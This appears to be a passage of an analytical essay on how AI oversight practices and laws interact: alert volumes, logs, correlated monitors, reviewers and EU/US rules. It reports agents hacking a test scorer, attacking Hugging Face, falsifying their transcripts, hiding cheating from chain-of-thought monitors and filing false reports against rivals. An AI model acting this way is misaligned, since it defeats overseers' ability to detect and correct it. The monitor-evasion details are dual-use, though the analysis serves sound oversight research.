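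The firm's staff can read 500 alerts a day. If they read them in no particular order, the number of true alerts they see is

500 × 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 4.5

So they see 4 or 5 of the 90 true alerts, which means they learn of less than 5% of harmful actions even though the monitor flags 90%.

Now suppose the firm cuts false alerts twentyfold, so that the monitor wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless actions, or about 500 a day. The total falls to 590 alerts, and the same staff see

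500 × 90 / (90 + 500) ≈ 76

The monitor is no better at catching harmful actions than before. It just wastes less of the readers' time.

The firm could also hire more people to read alerts. The table shows how many true alerts staff would see with each monitor if they could read 500 or 1,000 alerts a day.

| Monitor | Staff read 500 | Staff read 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions | 4.5 | 8.9 |
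| Wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless actions | 76.3 | 90 |

Doubling the staff adds about 4.5 true alerts with the noisy monitor and 13.7 with the accurate one, so monitor accuracy and reviewer capacity are complements here. They also pass the usual test, since the counts with both improvements and with neither add up to 94.5 (90 + 4.5), more than the 85.2 (8.9 + 76.3) for the two improvements made separately.

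Monitor accuracy and review staff stop being complements if the firm can hire enough people. A staff that could read all 10,089 alerts would see every true one even with the noisy monitor, so greater accuracy would only save wages. If a firm that can read 500 alerts a day expands its capacity beyond about 2,040, it gains more from the extra staff with the noisy monitor than with the accurate one, which makes accuracy and staff substitutes.

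Few firms are likely to get that far. OpenAI allows its responders 30 minutes for the most severe alerts. If every alert took that long, reading 500 a day would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. Reading all 10,089 would take about 630 people.

The monitor and the reviewers are complements in the same example. Reviewers who read 500 random actions a day without a monitor would come across a harmful one about every 20 days. If there are no reviewers, nobody reads the monitor's 90 true alerts. With both, reviewers see 4 or 5 harmful actions a day, even with the noisy monitor.

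A monitor this noisy is plausible. With the error rates of Anthropic's automated check, the monitor in this example would produce about 4,000 false alerts and 83 true ones. Staff who read 500 alerts would see about 10 of the true ones. Anthropic avoids much of this problem because its check blocks the actions it flags, so staff don't need to review most of them.

Cutting false alerts usually means missing more harmful actions, because the simplest way to do it is to make the monitor stricter about what it flags. Suppose the stricter monitor catches only 70 of the 100 harmful actions but still wrongly flags just 0.05% of harmless ones. Staff would then see about 61 true alerts, which is fewer than 76 but far more than 4 or 5. A firm with an overloaded alert channel should therefore probably accept a lower catch rate.

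Ranking alerts can help as much as reducing them. If half of the true alerts are among the 500 that the noisy monitor rates most serious, the same staff will see 45 true alerts a day by reading those 500 first. OpenAI's new system partly works this way, because only the most severe alerts page someone at night.

These figures all assume that a person who reads a true alert recognizes it. But after a hundred false alerts, people have good reason to expect the next one to be false, and they may close it too quickly. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is similar to approval fatigue. If it made readers miss half of the true alerts they opened, the noisy monitor's figure would fall from 4 or 5 to about 2. With the accurate monitor, roughly one alert in seven is real, so readers have more reason to stay careful.

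The count also leaves out timing. Someone who read an alert the next morning would have been too late to help PocketOS, but could have stopped an attack that took days to develop, like the one on Hugging Face.

### What an unread log is worth

A log has some value even if a company never monitors it, because people can decide to read it later. After an incident, the company can hire reviewers or buy a monitor, but it can't go back and record what its agents did.

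The Hugging Face investigations relied on records of this kind. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its own investigation had found the same outside account. By comparing records, the two companies concluded within a day that they were probably investigating the same incident.

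METR could then study what the agents had been trying to do. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, though OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. The network alerts alone could hardly have revealed either motive.

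The records also showed what to fix. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its agents to ask for help or stop when a task is broken. This resembles Gomez's escalation channel, which gave agents with faulty tests a way out. OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch.

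Developers can also use old transcripts to improve monitoring. OpenAI ran its auto-review system, which checks an agent's riskier commands before they run, on transcripts from the incident. In preliminary tests, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Without a log, OpenAI would have had to wait for another attack to learn whether the system would flag such actions.

METR proposes that AI companies routinely log cases of agent misbehaviour and learn from them by investigating the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

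Reading a large log after the fact is still expensive and imperfect. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had slanted their reports.

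Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so METR had to reconstruct the times. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had falsified some of the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different runs or records. A firm that wants to rely on its logs should store them where its agents can't reach them and record the time of every action.

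Logs might also deter misconduct, at least by people. Suppose an engineer can save $100 worth of time by giving an agent a key to live systems. There is a 2% chance that this causes a visible incident, and being identified as the person responsible would cost the engineer $10,000. If a log always identifies that person, the expected penalty is $200, so the shortcut isn't worth taking. Without a log, if the firm would identify the right person only one time in five, the expected penalty falls to $40 and the shortcut becomes worthwhile. Nobody has to read the log until an incident occurs, but the deterrent works only for harm that would be noticed anyway, such as a deleted database. An unread log does little to deter an engineer who expects an agent to copy customer data without anyone noticing.

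In ExploitGym, by contrast, expecting a check seems to have prolonged the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had found the answer to their task by cheating and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way, although OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. This belief didn't stop them from cheating. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data set showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some went on attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answer. Their behavior is a reason to doubt that telling agents about a log will deter them.

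In the earlier example of a strict chain, a log by itself lost $20,000 a year. With these later benefits, the log would pay for itself if the lessons the firm drew from it prevented more than 4% of the $500,000 of expected harm, before counting the cost of reading it. Like a separate cost, this benefit doesn't affect whether the practices are complements, but it makes logging alone much less likely to be worse than nothing.

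How much the public benefits from a log depends on who can read it. OpenAI agreed to let METR see unredacted transcripts but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published findings. Canadian officials have had more difficulty. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI can do this only if it has kept its records.

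But British Columbia's attorney general said in September, while announcing a lawsuit against OpenAI, that the province couldn't get the records of the Tumbler Ridge case itself (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI has also asked a court to review the provincial privacy office's order to hand over documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

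## Can adding one oversight practice weaken another?

Yes, though the second practice usually still helps. It just adds less than it would have by itself, which makes the two practices substitutes. In a few experiments, a system with both practices did worse than a system with one. Most of these losses occurred where a check had more power than its accuracy justified, such as a weak reviewer that could rewrite good code or a rule that removed any agent that another agent reported.

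### Training on a monitor's verdicts

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works only while the agent writes down what it is really doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about what they were doing quite openly, so OpenAI could plausibly say that better monitors would have caught them. A developer with such a monitor may be tempted to use it in training too, lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor finds signs of cheating.

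In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, while a second model read its chain of thought. When they penalized signs of cheating in its reasoning, the model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning but kept cheating.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes later work with similar results. In one study, training that judged only a model's output still made its reasoning less informative, and the effect spread to other tasks. But some settings produced honest models and others evasive ones, depending on how strong the detector and the training pressure were.

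An invented example shows how this could become an outright loss. A model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor catches 90 of them and misses 10. Training against the monitor halves the cheating but cuts the monitor's catch rate to 20%, so it now catches 10 cheating runs and misses 40. Alerts have fallen by 89%, so the developer may think the problem is nearly solved, but undetected cheating has quadrupled. At a 20% catch rate, training would have to eliminate more than 87.5% of the cheating to reduce the amount that goes undetected.

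Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the training process. Anthropic reported in April that a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The error affected office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a few science and mathematics tasks. It also affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

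The AI safety group Redwood Research criticised the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which also describes a smaller, earlier error with Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. That is right if the inspector knew what to look for, because 8% of episodes were affected and 100 samples would have had a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. The smaller error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

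OpenAI found that some of its automated graders had also seen models' reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the rewards, and its measure of how well monitors can read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant.

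The review concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader penalized it only in those runs, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its average score. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed something like this. It also thought the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, so the main loss would be early evidence about the model's goals.

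Anthropic's tests of its own training monitors suggest that repeated feedback makes the monitors easier to evade. The company took examples of cheating that the monitors reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. When the model had one attempt, every rewrite still scored high enough for Anthropic to treat the cheating as a severe issue. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% scored below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train against these monitors.

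A developer can still act on what a monitor finds. Anthropic says it looks for the cause of a problem, such as a faulty reward, and fixes that instead of rewarding the model for avoiding alerts. It also keeps its monitors out of the tests it uses to develop the fix, much as a teacher holds back exam questions. A firm that only buys agents can make a milder version of the same mistake by repeatedly rewording its instructions until the alerts stop.

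### Monitors with the same blind spots

An AI monitor often runs on the same model as the agent it checks, or on a similar one. If the monitor and the agent tend to fail on the same cases, the monitor will miss many of the agent's mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth about

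k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only about 2.2. However many similar models a firm added, the number could not rise above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The same correlation gives a rough idea of what a second monitor adds. If two monitors each miss a share q of harmful actions, they both miss

q² + φq(1 − q)

When each monitor misses 20% of cases (q = 20%), both miss 4% if they are independent and about 10% if φ is 0.39. At that correlation, adding the second monitor still helps, but it raises the catch rate from 80% to about 90% instead of 96%. People disagree on many of the sentence pairs, so the correlation could be quite different for monitors of agents.

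Voting can turn the smaller gain into a loss. On two further sets of questions, a majority vote of all nine models was right 77.7% of the time on one and 88.7% on the other, while the best single model was right 84.2% and 91.2% of the time. The weaker models shared enough errors to outvote the best one. A firm can avoid this by letting any one monitor raise an alert. Adding a monitor then can't reduce the number of harmful actions caught, but it will add false alarms.

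Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training didn't eliminate their shared errors.

Similar models also overrate one another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen model mark the answers of other models. It judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this can happen because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues also found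 that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, so the problem may grow.

A different reviewer can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

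The least independent monitor is a model that checks its own work in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated their own actions as safer and more correct in that conversation than in a fresh one. In one test, the researchers planted instructions in a project's files to trick the model into writing insecure code. The model was five times as likely to approve the resulting code when reviewing it in the conversation where it was written.

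Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect by itself, so the bias seems to come from the layout of the conversation. Opening a new conversation for each check is an easy way to avoid most of it. The bias is much weaker when a monitor checks other models' work, so developers who test it only on such work could easily miss the bias and trust the monitor too much.

### When a reviewer breaks working code

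A reviewer that can change the work, not just flag problems, can make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent running GPT-5.5, wrote programs for 116 problems. A second model then read each program without running it and produced a final version.

| Writer and reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
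|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

In the last row, Codex's review cost money and lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. Codex repaired 3 of Claude's 10 faulty programs but broke 13 of the 106 working ones.

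Whether such a review pays depends on how good the original work is. If a reviewer fixes a share a of faulty programs and breaks a share b of working ones, it helps only when the share of programs that were already correct is below

a / (a + b)

Codex's rates on Claude's programs were 30% and about 12%, which puts the threshold at about 71%. So the same reviewer might help a writer that is right 60% of the time and harm one that is right 90% of the time. The threshold is rough because the 30% comes from only ten programs. But the formula shows how a review that was useful last year could become harmful after the firm upgrades its agent.

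A reviewer that can only accept or reject work can't break anything, but it still has to tell good work from bad. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, written for the same request. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Every model's rejection rate for wrong programs was at most 15 percentage points higher than its rate for correct ones. A firm that used one of these models as its only check would either let most errors through or send back about half of its good work.

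### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

Adding a second checker can also make the first one less careful. Suppose one person working alone catches 60% of errors. Two people who each kept up that standard would catch 84% if their misses were independent. If each relaxes because the other is there, the pair catches less than 84%, but it still does better than one careful person unless each catches less than about 37%.

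People seem to make less effort when software gives them a confident answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found this with AI predictions in an online fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Making less effort is sensible if the predictions are usually right, but it means a firm can't assume its reviewers will work as hard after it installs a monitor.

Srinivasan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of neglected responsibility among AI agents. They had teams of nine agents build software for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis. Teams running Mythos Preview caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent running the same model. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

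Adding review didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, agents that reviewed one another, and a manager that reviewed everything, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to focus on safety. Requiring agents to escalate safety concerns to the manager didn't reliably work either, nor did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The safety lead described earlier did better.

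To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix the problem. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than a team. Accounting for all three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points. The largest part of that reduction, 12.9 points, came from adding whether any agent had tried a fix. Much of the trouble was therefore that agents saw a problem and treated it as someone else's job, which more monitoring wouldn't solve.

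This explanation is plausible but not certain. The AI that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, so it may have been more inclined to see neglect in runs that ended badly, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The pattern was also weaker in a second task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. With four of the models, teams did 12 to 17 points worse than a single agent, and with Mythos Preview they did 3 points worse. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

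In these results, the reviews added little but did no damage. The large loss came from dividing the work among nine agents.

### False reports

Agents can use an escalation channel to report problems, but also to harm competitors. The agents in Gomez's experiment reported faulty tests accurately, but they had nothing to gain from a false report.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that marketed products on social media, chatbots that competed for users, and fishing companies that shared a lake. Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and under the simplest arrangement, a single report was enough to remove an agent.

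In some runs, the researchers created the bad actors by training a model on insecure code and bad advice, which had nothing to do with the simulations. These agents still used false reports to eliminate rivals. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the system removed honest agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents filed mostly accurate reports, perhaps because stopping a competitor from overfishing left more fish for them.

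In other runs, the researchers created bad actors by instructing agents to win at all costs, sometimes adding a hint or an explicit instruction to misuse reports. Across the three simulations and four kinds of bad actor, the simplest rule did worse than removing agents at random in 5 of 12 settings. The table shows those five. A score of 1 equals random removal, and higher scores are better.

| Setting | Remove anyone reported | Check each report first | Check reports and track reporters' reliability |
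|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, explicit instruction to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, explicit instruction | 0.74 | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, instruction to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, explicit instruction | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.23 |

A score below 1 means that the rule tended to remove honest agents faster than bad ones, leaving a larger share of bad agents than if nobody could file reports. When even a very small AI model checked each report, four of the five scores rose above 1. Reporting and checking are therefore complements in these settings, and adopting reporting alone can be worse than adopting neither.

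The best all-round rule also tracked each agent's reliability. An agent starts with a score of 2/3, and after v valid reports and f false ones its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets how heavily false reports count. If k is 3, one false report cuts the score to 1/3 and a second cuts it to 1/6. The system checks a target only when the scores of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3, so an agent that has lied once can no longer trigger a check by itself. Because each further lie costs more than the last, an agent can't protect its score for long by mixing honest reports with false ones.

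A harsher rule, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, worked very well against some bad actors but scored only 0.72 in one chatbot setting. It also removed honest agents for occasional mistakes. A firm that disciplines staff for false alarms could likewise punish honest mistakes, and might also discourage people from reporting anything.

Most firms' agents don't compete for survival, and few firms would shut down an agent based only on another agent's report. The results are most relevant to marketplaces and social platforms where agents with different owners interact.

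### Does visible oversight encourage riskier use?

Oversight can also make people less careful. As shown earlier, it raises total harm if it causes risky use to grow by more than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of harm it catches. Nobody seems to have measured that growth directly, but some data give an idea of its likely size.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for the pattern mentioned earlier: experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of turns to 9%. These figures don't show that visible oversight made people bolder, because experience could explain both trends. The product also asked for approval by default, so some users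 may just have changed a setting they disliked.

Even if oversight did cause the change, the direct effect on harm might be small. Approval prompts stopped only about 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of paid testers. If all sessions are equally risky, raising the share of sessions without approvals from 20% to 40% would let through about 3% more harm. The extra interruptions could plausibly prevent that much. The increase would be larger if people gave the agent riskier work in sessions without approvals.

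Business customers who adopted the automated check in Claude Code submitted about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic. If the check caused that increase, and risk grew in proportion, it would need to catch at least 20% of harm to keep total harm from rising (0.25/1.25). It blocked 89% of the planted commands. At that rate, risky use would have to grow by more than 800% before total harm rose, or by about 680% for users who replaced manual approval with the check.

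Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is some evidence against a large increase in risk, but users chose which mode to use, and the comparison doesn't account for any growth in the total number of sessions.

The psychological evidence is mixed. In three experiments reported in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), automation made people take fewer risks overall, but they took more risks when the automation was more reliable. Oversight might also lead people to take more risks if it makes an agent seem more dependable. Participants in the silent-defect study told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they had more confidence in the AI or thought the stakes were low,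 so some of them relaxed deliberately. A firm could measure the effect properly by running the same check on all its agents, telling only a random half of its staff about it, and comparing what the two groups let their agents do.

Approval prompts have already created a problem for the automated check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed the agent to run almost anything. If left in force, such rules would also have let commands skip the automated check, so Anthropic's software ignores the broadest ones while the check is on. A firm should look for similar workarounds before adding a monitor to an existing approval system.

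## Can a law that mandates only some practices reduce safety?

A law that mandates only some practices can, in theory, reduce safety. In one economic model, a modest safety requirement for one firm leads another firm to cut its own safety work by more than the requirement adds. No known study has found this happening under an AI law, but most of the relevant laws are new or are not yet in force. The most closely studied one, New York City's rule on hiring software, seems to have been too weak to do much good or harm.

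### When one firm leaves safety to another

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which a general developer builds an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator announces its rules first, and both firms always obey them. The developer then sets the product's level of safety, which the specialist can raise but not lower. The firms share the revenue, which rises in proportion to the final level of safety. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so a second unit costs three times as much as the first. If either firm withdraws, neither earns anything.

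Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 1, the firms split the revenue equally, and both have a cost coefficient of 0.25. If the developer supplies safety of a and the final level is b, their profits are

Developer: 0.5b − 0.25a²

Specialist: 0.5b − 0.25(b − a)²

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue. With these numbers, each firm adds 1.0, final safety is 2.0, and each firm earns 0.75.

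Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6, which is less than the 2.0 it already reaches. The developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 1.6 even without help. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist adds 1.6 and stops there, because going further would cost more than it earns. Contributing nothing raises the developer's profit from 0.75 to 0.80, so the developer does that, and final safety falls from 2.0 to 1.6. The table shows this case and several others.

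| Floor for developer | Floor for specialist | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| None | 3.0 | 0.55 | 3.0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only floors between 1.5 and 2.0 reduce safety in this example. With a lower floor, the developer earns more by contributing as before. A floor above 2.0 makes the product safer than it was without regulation, though the specialist may lose all its profit. Adding a floor of 1.0 for the developer to the 1.6 floor for the specialist restores safety to 2.0, the same level as with no law.

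In the last row, slightly higher floors for both firms improve safety and increase both firms' profits. Each firm gains when the other adds safety, but neither can trust the other to add more than is in its own interest unless the law requires it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The paper proves that, with costs of this form, some floor on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both firms get part of the revenue. This result assumes that the split is fixed. With the 1.6 floor, the two firms together earn 0.96, down from 1.50 without regulation. If they could renegotiate and cut the developer's share to 39%, the developer would do better by contributing again than by not contributing. Safety would return to 2.0 and joint profit would rise to about 1.48. The developer would want something in return, since its own profit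 would fall to about 0.63. The paper also gives an example of backfiring in which the firms do bargain over the split, but the floor in that example is only 2% below the unregulated level, so safety falls by only 2%.

The model divides duties between firms, not between practices. It also treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply, and the damage arises because the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. If the developer's contribution were something the specialist couldn't replace, such as a record of what the agent did, the specialist might be unable to comply without it and would drop out. The developer would then lose its revenue too, so it would have a reason to keep supplying the record. A law that covers only one firm is therefore most likely to backfire where the firms' safety work overlaps, and less likely where each firm supplies a necessary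 part that the other can't.

### The theory of the second best

The general idea behind such results goes back at least to *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), in which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others isn't necessarily an improvement. A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. Breaking it up normally helps consumers, because competing firms produce more and charge less. But if nobody can limit the pollution, the extra output also causes more pollution, and the public may end up worse off.

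A legislature that can't require all four oversight practices has the same difficulty. It may know that the full set is best, but it can't conclude from this that three practices are better than two. In the strict chain described earlier, a firm with three practices lost $60,000 a year and a firm with one lost $20,000. The theorem removes a reason for assuming that partial reform will succeed, but it doesn't show that partial reform will fail, so each partial mandate needs its own evidence.

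### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring all four practices. Its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The Act gives duties to both the firm that develops a system (the "provider") and the firm that uses it (the "deployer").

American rules are narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025.

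| Rule | Logging | Monitoring | Escalation | Human review | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers | Build in automatic logs (Article 12) | Track the system after sale (Article 72) | Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Design the system so people can oversee and stop it (Article 14) | Articles 12 and 14: December 2027 or August 2028. Articles 72 and 73: formally August 2026 |
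| EU AI Act, deployers (Article 26) | Keep logs for at least six months | Monitor the system in use | Report risks and suspend use | Assign trained people with authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | None specified | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 15 days, and an anonymous internal channel for staff | None specified | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None specified | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | None specified | January 2027 |
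| Illinois SB 315 | None specified | Annual outside audit from 2028 | Incident reports | None specified | January 2027 |
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | None specified | Ongoing monitoring | Appeals for people affected | Trained overseers who can intervene | April 2026 |

The three state laws mostly require companies to disclose how they manage risk, so the entries under "monitoring" overstate what the laws require. A published framework may commit a company to monitoring its agents, but the state doesn't specify how. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first annual audits any American state has required of these developers.

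Memorandum M-25-21 instead requires agencies to stop using a "high-impact" AI system if it lacks any of a set of minimum practices. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The required practices include monitoring, human oversight, testing before use, and an assessment of the likely effects.

That rule suits a strict chain well, because an agency must adopt the full set of practices or go without the system, which rules out combinations that cost money and achieve little. The rule is too strict if the practices are closer to parallel barriers, since an agency might give up a useful system that has three good safeguards out of four. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, which avoids that loss but permits partial adoption again.

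### How well do the European duties fit together?

The Act links its practices explicitly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the article, which requires a system's logs to record events relevant to the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use, so a log that nobody could use for monitoring wouldn't comply.

The Act's duties on human oversight cover most of what reviewers need. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design each system so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority". If a deployer has reason to think that a system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider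 and the authorities. The Act therefore links an alert to a decision, which OpenAI's rules did not clearly do in June 2026.

The Act's reporting deadlines are better suited to learning from an incident than to stopping it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers have at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive ones. They must then investigate and correct the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access in less than 13 hours, so a firm needs a much faster internal reporting route. The Act leaves its details to the firm.

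The AI Act's provisions on automation bias are also limited. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with the design and context that cause the bias. The experiments on human review support that criticism, because the reviewers who missed silent defects usually didn't know what to test, and a warning about over-reliance wouldn't have told them.

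The Act's scope is a bigger limitation. A coding agent that maintains booking software for car-rental firms probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so a European version of PocketOS could have the same accident without breaching any of these articles.

### A mandate that arrives in stages

The dates create another kind of partial mandate. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. Articles 12, 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

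Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the postponement didn't mention. As Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows, every provision without a special date has applied since 2 August 2026. Read literally, the law now requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems and report serious incidents, but doesn't yet require them to build in the logs they would need to do this well.

In practice, the gap is probably harmless. The article that defines high-risk systems is also postponed, so the two duties probably cover no systems before December 2027. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, seems to take this view, since its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the later dates for incident reporting too.

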